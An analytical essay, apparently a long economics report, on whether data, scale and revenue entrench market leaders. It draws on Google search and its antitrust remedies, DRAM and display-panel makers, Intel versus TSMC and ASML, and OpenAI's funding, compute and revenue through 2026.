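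Asking people to choose made little difference because most believed that Google was better. Trying Bing changed some minds, and two-thirds of those who kept it after choosing freely said it was better than they had expected. In a follow-up survey of the group whose default had been changed, 38% of those still on Bing preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to change back or couldn't be bothered.

To make results worse, the extension also reversed the order of the links on each page for some of the people using Bing. They noticed and rated Bing lower. Bing's share among them fell by an estimated 3.4 points, but the estimate is too noisy to rule out either no effect or a fall as large as 9 points. Similarly, Mehta's opinion cites an internal Google study in which the company expected to lose little revenue even if it made its results significantly worse.

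The researchers used these results to build a model of the US desktop market and simulated several changes:

| Simulated change | Google's share of US desktop search |
|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% |
| Everyone pays attention and can switch easily | 89.1% |
| Everyone knows how good both engines are | 79.7% |
| Both of the above | 75.8% |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% |
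| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% |

Making Bing the default everywhere switches the most people to it but leaves many with an engine they like less, a loss the researchers value at $73 per user per year. The two-week trial followed by a choice shifts 15 percentage points of market share with almost no loss to users.

Sharing Google's data doesn't change the result, because the data makes Bing only slightly better and few users would notice. In a version of the model where Bing's quality rises with its share, so that new users improve the results and better results draw more users, the effects of the other changes were only about 1% larger. That implies a loop gain of roughly 0.01, far below the 1 needed for a lead to keep growing.

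That figure covers only click data on desktop computers and depends on an uncertain estimate of how users respond to quality. The largest response that fits the data is about six times the central estimate, which would still leave the gain far below 1.

### Data or defaults

One reading of this evidence, which Klein and colleagues lean towards, is that data feedback tipped the market. They draw on a model by Schottmüller and Prüfer, who is also one of their co-authors. In that model, user data lowers the larger firm's cost of improving its product, so if a smaller firm invests in a better product, the larger one can imitate it at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors expect this and don't fund the smaller firm, so neither firm has much reason to innovate. The Cliqz results support the premise about user data, since a capable algorithm was not enough for rare queries.

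The other explanation is that returns to data flatten, and that Google's lead comes mostly from defaults and habit. In Allcott and colleagues' data, Google has nearly 99% of searches among users of its own Chrome browser and 22% among users of Microsoft's Edge, where Bing is the default. Some of that gap exists because people who prefer Google install Chrome, so it overstates the effect of the default.

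The second reading fits Bing better. Bing has enough users to be well along the learning curve, so Google's data would barely improve its results. Its problem is that too few people have tried it. The data loop is a more plausible barrier for firms the size of Cliqz, which have to get past the steep part of the curve before anyone would want to switch to them.

Neither reading explains Google's original lead. Google started in 1998 without any users and overtook AltaVista and Yahoo, largely because it ranked pages better, using the links between them. In the simulation, Google keeps about three-quarters of the market even when users have no inertia and know how good both engines are, because most of them still prefer it.

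The experiments also don't capture how quality could affect the choice of default search engine. An individual might not react to slightly worse results, but a company choosing for hundreds of millions of people may. Apple's services chief, Eddy Cue, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to make Bing its default. A small data advantage could therefore decide which search engine becomes the default, and being the default would then bring it more users.

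### The 2025 remedies

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 2 September, Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome. He also let Google keep paying for default placement, reasoning that a ban on payments would badly hurt the browser developers and phone makers that rely on the money. However, Google may no longer make those deals exclusive or require a partner to take one of its products in order to get another. In December 2025 Mehta also limited default contracts to one year, so that rivals can bid again each time.

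The ruling also requires Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of parts of its search index and some of the click and query data it uses to rank results, but not its advertising data. Google must sell them search results for up to five years while they build their own engines.

Although the case began two years before ChatGPT's release, the remedies extend to AI products. The ban on exclusive deals covers the Gemini app as well as Search and Chrome, and Google cannot stop a phone maker from also installing a rival's AI assistant. Mehta wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case." He thought the new AI companies had more money and better technology to challenge Google than any traditional search company in decades, except perhaps Microsoft. That was a reason to restrain Google less than the government wanted, since new rivals might create competition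 that a court order could not.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to suspend the data sharing and the sale of search results during the appeal. The Justice Department and a group of states cross-appealed in February. If the measurements above are right, the data will help small engines with rare queries and do little for Bing. The limits on contracts could do more, but only if a rival wins a default placement. A phone maker that can still collect Google's payments has little reason to take a lower offer, even if it can reconsider every year.

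### From search to chatbots

The way search engines learn from clicks doesn't transfer directly to chatbots. A click is a judgement on a fixed page, and the engine can use it the next time anyone enters the same query. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and users rarely mark it as right or wrong and may not know which it is. The developer has to turn scattered hints in conversations into training data before other users benefit. Coding assistants are the easiest place to check whether developers manage this, because a program either works or doesn't.

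Search data is more relevant to a chatbot when it looks things up on the web. It then needs a good index and good ranking, and rare questions are as hard for it as for a search engine. This is why AI companies have an interest in the data and search results that Google must now provide.

Users' ignorance of rival products could protect a leading AI assistant as much as it protects Google. Someone who has used only one assistant may underrate the others, as Google users underrated Bing, and a preinstalled assistant could benefit from the same inertia. But ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people without being the default on their phones, and trying a second chatbot takes a minute.

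In both search and AI, a follower can also learn from the leader's answers. The Chinese search engine's suggestions were better because it had access to the leader's system, and AI developers do something similar on a far larger scale when they train on a stronger model's output. Google could keep its click logs private until a court ordered it to share some of them, whereas an AI company has to sell the answers its rivals learn from.

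## Intel, memory chips and display panels: leaders that scale did not protect

Chip making looks even better suited to entrenchment than web search. The most advanced factories can cost more than $30 billion each, according to *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF. Few firms can afford one. Manufacturers get better at making a chip by making more of it, and the leader's profits pay for the next generation. Even so, American and then Japanese firms lost the lead in memory chips, Japan and Korea lost it in display panels, and Intel lost it in the most advanced processors.

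### What volume teaches a chip maker

A factory makes hundreds of identical chips on each silicon wafer, then cuts them apart and tests them. The share that work is the yield. A wafer costs about the same to process whatever its yield, so each working chip costs less as the yield rises. If a wafer costs $1,000 and holds 500 chips, each working chip costs $20 at a 10% yield and about $2.20 at 90%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that up to 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that the figure can fall below 10% with experience.

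Engineers raise the yield by tracing the faults in failed chips, so a firm that processes more wafers has more to learn from. But *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the improvement to deliberate work on yields rather than to volume alone.

Irwin and Klenow measured the effect in dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the working memory of computers. They used quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip, each with four times the capacity of the one before. They had no cost data, so they inferred costs from a model in which all firms sell at the same price and a firm with a larger market share must have lower costs.

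A chipmaker's costs fell by an average of 20% each time its experience doubled. That experience included its rivals' output, but a firm learned only about 30% as much from a chip made by a rival as from one it made itself. Firms learned as much from foreign rivals' chips as from those of domestic rivals.

Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of one type, of which the leader made 40 million and a follower made 20 million. If a firm learns 30% as much from a rival's chip as from its own, the leader has 58 million chips' worth of experience and the follower has 44 million. At a 20% learning rate, the leader's costs are about 8.5% lower. If firms learned only from their own chips, the gap would be 20%.

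Little of this experience helped with the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found that learning carried over meaningfully between generations in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven firms entered without having made the previous generation, and five left. New generations came every three to five years, so a leader had to rebuild most of its learning advantage each time.

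The evidence on whether learning carries over from one chip generation to the next is mixed. Irwin and Klenow's estimate for the 64K generation was large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, and found that learning regularly carried over. Like Irwin and Klenow, Gruber found that firms learn mostly from their own output, and about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

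### Memory chips: from America to Japan to Korea

American firms led the DRAM market in the 1970s, and Japanese firms repeatedly caught up with one generation of chips just as the Americans released the next. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains that the Japanese firms broke this pattern by developing two generations, the 16K and 64K chips, at once and by concentrating on manufacturing. In 1980 the computer maker Hewlett-Packard tested 16K chips from three suppliers in each country. Chips from the best American supplier had six times as many errors as chips from the worst Japanese one, and the Japanese chips were cheaper.

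The Japanese firms also invested a larger share of their sales in factories and equipment, 17.8% between 1973 and 1978 against 12% for the American firms. Companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba could use profits from their many other products to pay for chip factories during a slump, while American firms that sold only chips tended to cut back. Japan took the lead in the early 1980s, and most American producers, including Intel, stopped making DRAM.

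Samsung repeated the strategy against Japan with even heavier spending. Its chip division invested about 40% of its revenue between 1987 and 1992, twice the industry's average. The family that controlled the Samsung group could keep funding the division from the group's other businesses. The Korean government, which often directed investment in those years, initially doubted that the venture would work.

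Moving early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers then helped Samsung pass its rivals. The larger wafers needed 1.4 times the investment but produced 1.8 times the output. Samsung paid only 1.2 times as much because it bought its equipment in a recession, when suppliers offered discounts for trying new machines. Its investment per unit of output fell by a third.

The other choice was how to fit more memory cells onto a chip. Toshiba and NEC, the two largest producers, dug the cells into the silicon, while Samsung and Hitachi stacked them on top. Digging lowered yields, and Toshiba and NEC had to switch methods partway through development. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992.

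Korean chip makers such as Samsung imported 97% of their equipment in 1989, so they could buy machines that already included much of the progress toolmakers had made with earlier customers. They were also lucky that a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan put a floor under DRAM prices, which gave them time to recover their early investments. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for two generations of chip the agreement had the effect of raising Japanese costs by about 25%.

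*Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) argues that an experienced leader can have good reasons to turn down a new technique. Suppose a leader makes a product for $50 with a method it knows well, and a new method costs anyone $70 at first but $30 after some practice. An entrant that would spend $80 with the old method gains by adopting the new one at once. The leader's costs would rise by $20 a unit at first, so it may wait too long to switch.

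Samsung avoided this mistake once it was the leader. It ran a pilot line for 12-inch wafers in 1997, two to four years before its competitors, and raised its investment in 1998 while they were cutting theirs. Between 1993 and 2000, its annual investment in DRAM was 4.7 times the average of its four main Japanese rivals. Its designers and factory engineers also worked at the same site, which sped up the move from a working sample to mass production.

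Employees could still take that know-how to a competitor. Shin reports that a senior Samsung engineer moved in 2001 to Hynix (now SK Hynix), a struggling Korean competitor, and that the Samsung production methods the engineer introduced there were crucial to Hynix's recovery.

SK Hynix overtook Samsung in early 2025 through high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks DRAM chips beside an AI processor so that data can move faster. AI processor makers were a new class of customer who cared more about speed than price. SK Hynix became the main supplier to Nvidia, the largest of them, while Samsung's HBM took longer to pass Nvidia's tests.

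This lead lasted about three quarters. *Samsung remains world's biggest DRAM maker with 39% market share* (Shaik, 2026) reports that by the second quarter of 2026 Samsung had been first for three quarters in a row. SK Hynix's share had fallen from 39% to 26% in a year. *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座* (李) gives two reasons. HBM prices fell, which hurt SK Hynix most because it sold the most HBM, and SK Hynix's early long-term contracts limited what it could charge when the price of ordinary DRAM jumped.

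Samsung had 38% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter, SK Hynix 29% and the American firm Micron 21%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), which cites the research firm Counterpoint. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. Industry revenue rose 369% in a year, while the amount of memory sold rose by only about 4%. Because prices moved the revenue shares a great deal, changes in those shares are a poor guide to which firm makes the better product.

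Landini, Lee and Malerba (2017) simulated contests between established leaders and newcomers, and the old leader sometimes regained the lead. The outcome depended on how disruptive the new technology was and how capable the incumbents were initially. Samsung had the factories and the money to recover from being late to one product, whereas the Japanese firms had already let their investment fall far behind Samsung's.

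### Display panels: buying into a slump

Market share in flat panels shifted further and faster. Japan held about 95% of the market until the late 1990s, according to RIETI's *Knowledge, Heavy Manufacturing and Competitiveness*. The main product was the liquid-crystal display (LCD), used first in laptops and later in televisions.

A panel factory takes three or four years to build. When prices are high, many firms order one, and the new factories then open at about the same time and push prices down. The industry calls this the crystal cycle. An entrant that builds during the slump, when established firms have the least cash to invest, can get cheaper equipment and more attention from suppliers, and may start production as the next shortage begins.

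Korean firms entered the market this way. Orient Display, a panel vendor, writes in *China's Panel Industry Is Now the World's Largest* that Samsung and LG invested heavily through the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s and took nearly half the market. Japanese firms could not match that spending, so they licensed their technology to Taiwanese manufacturers, who became large competitors themselves.

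ITIF gives each country's share of the LCD market:

| | 2004 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 38% | 22% |
| South Korea | 36% | 4% |
| Japan | 22% | 4% |
| China | 0% | 72% |

China's entry into display panels depended on state money. Pamir Consulting, as reported by Nellis, estimated that the government bore 50% to 70% of the cost of investment. BOE, the largest Chinese panel maker, received an estimated $3.9 billion in subsidies between 2010 and 2021. ITIF says the theft of foreign technology also helped. A private competitor has to earn a return on a factory that can cost $7 billion, and it cannot do so for long against a firm that pays half or less of the cost of its own factory. In 2020 Samsung and LG announced plans to withdraw from most LCD production, according to EqualOcean's *China's Screen Dreams*.

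The Korean firms moved to organic light-emitting diode (OLED) screens, a newer technology that they dominated. By 2024 their share of that market had fallen from 96% to 45%, and China's was above half. ITIF estimates that the best Chinese products were still behind the best Korean ones, by at most 18 months. The Korean firms lost share despite their better products because many buyers would accept a slightly older screen at a lower price. Toolmakers also sold their machines to any panel maker that could pay, so firms could buy much of the skill they needed.

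### How Intel lost the lead in processors

As late as 2015, Shin contrasted these upheavals with Intel's lead in microprocessors, which had lasted more than four decades. Intel both designed and made its processors, and its factories were usually ahead of everyone else's.

Its next generation, called 10-nanometre although such names no longer correspond to any physical dimension, ended that record. Intel planned to sell the chips in 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019. It had tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single generation, using new materials and older versions of the lithography machines that print circuit patterns with light. For years, too many of the chips were defective. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other firms' designs, began volume production of a comparable generation in 2018. TSMC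 was making the generation after that by 2020, when Intel announced another delay.

Intel lost its lead in chip manufacturing to TSMC despite having more money. In 2018 its revenue was $71 billion and TSMC's was $34 billion. Intel spent $13.5 billion on research, against about $2.9 billion at TSMC, though Intel's figure includes the design of its processors, which TSMC's customers pay for themselves. Intel also spent more on factories and equipment, $15.2 billion against about $10.5 billion.

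Smartphones had meanwhile given TSMC a new class of customer. Intel turned down the chance to make the processor for the first iPhone because Apple offered less than Intel expected the chip to cost. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive at the time, said in 2013 that the cost forecast had been wrong and that Apple went on to sell a hundred times more than anyone expected. Apple later took its chips to TSMC, and its yearly phone releases gave TSMC a large, dependable order for each new process.

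The foundry model also helped AMD, Intel's direct rival in processors. AMD moved its main products to TSMC's factories in 2019 and so gained a manufacturing lead over Intel without owning an advanced factory.

Intel's sales kept growing for three years after it lost its technical lead, reaching $79 billion in 2021. They then fell to $53 billion by 2024.

Intel has been trying to win foundry work since 2021. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reports that Intel cancelled factories in three countries and then ran out of capacity. In November 2026 Intel announced the first outside customer for 18A, its most advanced process (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*), but did not name the customer. The contract shows that at least one chip designer now trusts Intel's process, but Intel is still far behind TSMC as a foundry.

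### Why TSMC and ASML have kept their leads

TSMC has led every generation since 2018. In the second quarter of 2026 it had 72.5% of foundry revenue, while Samsung was second with 5.9% (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes record earnings, revenue on course to grow 44% in the year, and a company increasingly open about its bargaining power.

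Samsung's small share shows that access to the same tools is not enough at this level. Samsung buys its most advanced lithography machines from the same supplier as TSMC and can spend the profits of its huge memory business, but it still struggles with yields. Much of the skill in a leading process lies in how engineers combine hundreds of steps, which a company can't buy from a supplier.

TSMC also learns from many customers. Apple, Nvidia and AMD all bring it designs and large orders, so it gains whichever of them does best. It sells no chips of its own, so they can show it their plans without helping a competitor. A customer switching to another manufacturer has to redesign its chip for that manufacturer's process, which can take more than a year. Buyers of memory or panels can change supplier far more easily because rival products are close substitutes.

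TSMC also took smaller technical risks than Intel. It made its first 7-nanometre chips with older lithography machines, used the newest machines for only a few layers the following year, and then relied on them more heavily. Meanwhile, the number of competitors fell. GlobalFoundries, then one of the few firms trying to keep up, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because of the cost.

TSMC's lead is only about eight years old. Samsung's lead in memory chips lasted more than thirty years and Intel's in processors more than forty, so TSMC's record doesn't prove that its lead is permanent.

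ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the newest lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Nikon and Canon of Japan led the lithography market in the 1990s. ASML passed them in the 2000s, partly by moving early to a new type of machine that prints through a thin layer of water.

EUV took about two decades to develop. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all bought shares in ASML in 2012 and helped pay for the research. An entrant would have to repeat that work and rebuild a network of specialist suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors. It would then compete for a few dozen sales a year to customers who already own ASML's machines. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. Reuters reported in 2020 that the Dutch government licensed one sale in 2018 but, after pressure from the United States, did not renew the licence when it lapsed in 2019. Chinese chip makers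 therefore cannot catch up by buying the newest equipment, as Chinese panel makers did.

ASML and TSMC have knowledge that a rival cannot get from a supplier, which the panel makers lacked. They also carry more of that knowledge from one generation to the next than memory makers did in most generations of DRAM, according to Irwin and Klenow. Their biggest customers have helped fund them, whereas panel and memory buyers often paid for the entrants' growth by switching to cheaper suppliers.

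### Which of these patterns AI resembles

AI developers replace their models every few months, whereas a DRAM generation lasts three to five years. Customers therefore get frequent chances to change supplier, and a developer that misses one technique soon falls behind. How far this weakens a lead depends on what carries over from one model to the next. A new model makes the old one obsolete, but the training software, the data and the staff's knowledge of what failed remain useful. Outsiders can't estimate this carry-over as Irwin and Klenow did for memory, because AI developers publish far less about their costs.

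AI developers share their main suppliers, as display makers did. Most train on Nvidia's processors. Google designs its own, but it relies on outside manufacturers and the same few memory makers. A follower can buy the same generation of hardware as the leader if it has the money. But while Samsung bought its 8-inch equipment at a discount because sellers needed customers, AI firms in 2026 are competing for scarce hardware. 凤凰网 reports that most new memory factories will not open until 2028. Shortages favour whoever signed large contracts early, which could be the leader or a rival with a rich parent company.

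AI most clearly resembles memory chips and displays in its reliance on outside capital. Investors, and parent companies such as Alphabet, fund AI developers that could not pay for their computing power from sales, much as the Samsung group funded its chip division. Private investors may lose patience sooner than a family-controlled group or a government. Chinese developers might eventually receive state support like BOE's, although export controls limit what that money can buy.

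Most AI customers can change models with little trouble, so they look more like memory buyers than like TSMC's customers. That could change if companies build their operations around one developer's agents, since replacing those agents might be closer to redesigning a chip.

TSMC and ASML have know-how that rivals can neither buy nor infer from the product, and this is the advantage AI firms would most like to have. Distillation makes that hard for any developer that sells access to its models. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research would be better protected, but it would give up the revenue from selling access to that model.

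## OpenAI: the first mover and who paid for its compute

OpenAI has described its revenue flywheel more explicitly than any other AI developer. In the January 2026 post, Friar reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Over the same years, annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar wrote that better models bring wider use and that "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation".

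In July, OpenAI repeated the claim in *Building abundant intelligence*. Friar added that private capital and commercial partners also support the growth, but gave no amounts.

### Why the two curves rise together

In all three years, OpenAI had about $10 billion of annualised revenue per gigawatt of compute, which is consistent with a shortage of chips. Friar believes more compute would have brought in customers faster. But if so, compute was driving revenue, and the chips would have had the same effect whoever paid for them.

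The flywheel argument also assumes that revenue drives compute, but the timing makes that harder to believe. Friar writes that a developer has to commit to compute years in advance. OpenAI must have arranged much of its 2025 capacity when its annualised revenue was $6 billion or less, so investors and suppliers were betting on sales it had not yet made.

Better models could also have increased both revenue and compute, by attracting customers and persuading investors to pay for data centres. The figures do not show whether OpenAI was pulling away from its rivals, which were also growing fast.

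### Revenue, losses and outside money

OpenAI's accounts give a better idea of who paid. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives figures from the audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. For 2026, *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (CBINEWS, 2026) and *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026) relay the Wall Street Journal's coverage of OpenAI's reports to investors. The operating loss in the table is the cost of running the business, including the value of shares given to staff, minus revenue.

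| | Revenue | Operating loss | New capital | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2bn annualised | Not public | A reported $10bn from Microsoft, over several years | Microsoft's cloud |
| 2024 | $3.7bn | $8.8bn | $6.6bn | Microsoft's cloud, with some capacity from Oracle |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | $20.9bn | $40bn round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group | Plans for about $1.4 trillion over eight years |
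| 2026 | $22.4bn in nine months | $35.1bn in nine months | $122bn round, then $11bn of a later one | About $730bn in signed contracts |

OpenAI's widely quoted net loss for 2025, $38.5 billion, is larger than its operating loss because it includes a big change in the value of investors' stakes, which was not money spent on compute.

In 2025 OpenAI had $13.1 billion of revenue. It spent $7.5 billion on serving customers and $5.7 billion on sales and marketing, which left nothing for its $19.2 billion of research and development. In 2024, its $3.7 billion of revenue also roughly matched the cost of serving customers and selling to them. On this reckoning, investors paid for the development of the next models.

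The share of OpenAI's compute bill that customers covered depends on how its revenue is allocated. Microsoft charged OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.6 billion for research and development, which Zitron thinks was mostly for training models, and $6 billion for serving customers. If customers paid only for serving, they covered 36% of these two charges together. Spreading revenue evenly over all of OpenAI's costs gives a similar share, 38%. The share could be at most 76%, if all revenue went towards Microsoft's bill and investors paid for everything else, including staff.

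Customers probably covered a little over a third of OpenAI's compute costs. The estimate is rough because Microsoft's charges may include its share of OpenAI's sales, and because OpenAI had also started renting compute from other suppliers.

Revenue covered 30% of OpenAI's total costs in 2024, 38% in 2025 and 39% in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it covered 43%. Revenue that quarter was $10 billion, and the adjusted operating loss, which excludes $2.6 billion of staff shares, was $10.9 billion. That loss was 109% of revenue, down from 150% in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

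OpenAI expects its revenue to cover a smaller share of its cash spending in 2026 than in 2025. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) puts its cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in, at $8 billion in 2025 and a forecast $45 billion in 2026, up from the $25 billion that OpenAI expected in February. Adding each year's burn to its revenue gives a rough total for cash spending. Customers paid for about 62% of that total in 2025 but would pay for only about 44% in 2026, when OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue. The 2025 share is somewhat overstated because OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.6 billion at the end of the year.

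### Why a $70 billion run rate became $50 billion

Mills (2026) reported on 29 September, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later the reported figure was $50 billion, though sales hadn't fallen. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to show investors how OpenAI would compare with Anthropic if both counted the full price of sales through cloud partners.

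The $20 billion difference is roughly what those partners keep in a year. As with Anthropic, some of that money goes to companies that build rival models.

The $50 billion figure fits the quarterly accounts. According to 赵 in *二季度收入仅增18%！OpenAI“暴雷”，远低于Anthropic*, the annual run rate was $40 billion in August, which matches third-quarter revenue of $10 billion.

OpenAI then expected to reach a $70 billion run rate by the end of December, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). But at the end of November it was still at about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was about 20% below its internal target, which must have been a little over $60 billion.

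### Suppliers that are also investors

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onwards, and for years OpenAI bought nearly all its compute from Microsoft. The 2025 bill was larger than both Microsoft's total investment and OpenAI's revenue for the year. When the two companies renegotiated their partnership in October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

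AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed compute contracts for OpenAI, including that commitment and about $300 billion with Oracle, a software company that now builds data centres. The $730 billion is about 21 times the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. The total counts some contracts at their maximum value, and most of them have no published cancellation terms, so OpenAI may pay less.

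The arrangement with Oracle is a form of credit. Oracle borrows money to build the data centres, and OpenAI pays for them as it uses them. OpenAI's planned compute bill to 2030 rose by more than 40% between February and July, although the later figure may cover more kinds of infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Yet its forecast cash burn over roughly the same years fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, partly because partners were carrying much of the cost of building.

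Amazon pledged $50 billion of the $122 billion round that OpenAI announced in March 2026, and Nvidia and SoftBank pledged $30 billion each. Amazon rents compute to OpenAI and Nvidia makes most of the chips OpenAI uses, so these two companies, which pledged about two-thirds of the round, expected to get some of their money back as sales.

Critics call such deals circular. Under Nvidia's first plan, from September 2025, it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, roughly $10 billion for each gigawatt of Nvidia systems that OpenAI installed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had estimated that Nvidia earns about $35 billion from a one-gigawatt data centre. Nvidia would therefore receive about $35 billion in orders for each $10 billion it invested, and its own money would pay for more than a quarter of them. Its reported sales would rise, which could raise its share price and make the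 next investment easier. Nvidia later replaced this plan with the $30 billion investment.

Critics worry that these sales make demand for AI look stronger than end customers' spending can support, and that everyone involved would suffer if OpenAI fell short. The shares of its suppliers move with news about its revenue. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records that on 8 October, when the $50 billion figure came out, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 8%, Oracle fell 6% and Nvidia fell 3%. It does not claim that the news caused the falls.

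There is less evidence that OpenAI's revenue is circular. In 2025 SoftBank paid it $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together 9% of its revenue, so most of its sales went to customers who weren't also major backers. The circularity is mainly in the funding of compute, the first step of the flywheel, where suppliers' money takes the place of revenue.

Suppliers also have reason to fund more than one developer, because they gain from selling to every developer that can pay. Parekh's *AI* (2026), which compares the compute plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, points out that Nvidia backs both companies. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in Anthropic. Suppliers' money therefore widens OpenAI's lead much less than one would expect from the headline amounts.

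### What happened to the early lead

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Rivals took about a year to match it, with Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. OpenAI pulled ahead again in September 2024 with o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, only four months later.

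Even so, OpenAI still looked dominant in the autumn of 2025. By Axios's account, Google's Gemini models then passed OpenAI's, and Google began to take some of OpenAI's consumer business. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, helped by its coding tool. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and was back among the leaders on important benchmarks, while its coding tool, Codex, closed much of the gap with Anthropic's. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level, and Google was close behind.

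OpenAI's compute grew almost tenfold between 2023 and 2025, but its lead in models shrank from about a year to almost nothing. That is hard to reconcile with a loop gain above 1, at least in capability. The shrinking lead doesn't show that the compute was wasted, since OpenAI might have fallen behind without it. Google, for example, could spend the profits of a much larger business.

The lead in users lasted longer. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and in July 2026 OpenAI said its models had more than a billion active users. But most of them pay nothing, and growth has slowed. OpenAI started showing them advertisements in February 2026, and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the advertising business reached a run rate of $1 billion in August. That was about 2% of the company's total run rate in September. So far, having the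 most users has been worth much less than having the tools businesses want.

### Missed targets, a recovery and another stall

In April 2026, Axios relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its internal targets for both revenue and users. It also relayed a report that Friar had privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if revenue didn't grow faster. This is the flywheel in reverse, since OpenAI had committed to the compute first and needed the revenue to arrive in time.

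OpenAI's revenue grew only 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and several senior executives left, including the chief revenue officer. CBINEWS reports that some shareholders were disappointed because they had expected OpenAI to close the gap with Anthropic faster.

OpenAI launched new models in July and cut the price of one of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Third-quarter revenue then rose by almost half. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits the models, the lower prices and a greater focus on agents. Sales to businesses doubled and now make up more than half of revenue. Some of the growth came from customers who do more work with AI when it gets cheaper, so it doesn't show how much they respond to better models alone. OpenAI could afford the price cuts because investors had already supplied the cash.

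Growth stopped after September. GPT-6.2 had tied for first place on benchmarks, but Forlini says its poor reception was at least partly to blame. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding instead, although he praised its ability to operate a computer. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers have not increased their spending.

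In eight months, OpenAI went from missing its targets to growing rapidly and then back to missing them. It will probably end 2026 with about 16% more revenue than it had earlier predicted, but its run rate is well below the target it set in the autumn. OpenAI's revenue, like Anthropic's, responded within a few months to how well each new model was received.

### Customers or investors

The case that the flywheel worked rests on counting outside capital as part of it, because ChatGPT's early lead attracted that capital. Suppliers would not normally plan hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres around a company with $2 billion of annualised revenue, but they and investors backed OpenAI because it had the best-known product and the most users. The compute they paid for let it serve far more customers, and its revenue rose from $3.7 billion to an expected $35 billion in two years. With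 that money it also recovered from a bad first half of 2026, which a smaller company might not have survived.

The first argument against revenue entrenching OpenAI's lead is how much money came from investors. The March 2026 round alone was about three times all the revenue OpenAI earned from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Investors covered the cost of research, the part of the loop that is supposed to produce the next lead. OpenAI's rivals also had large sources of funding. Anthropic, which had passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue earlier in the year, raised more than $80 billion from investors when it listed on the stock market in November, and Google can draw on Alphabet's profits.

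The second case is stronger on entrenchment. Being first did bring OpenAI capital, which brought it compute and customers. But rivals could raise enough to keep up, leaving OpenAI with much more of all three but hardly any lead in models. Its brand and users seem to be the most durable part of its early advantage.

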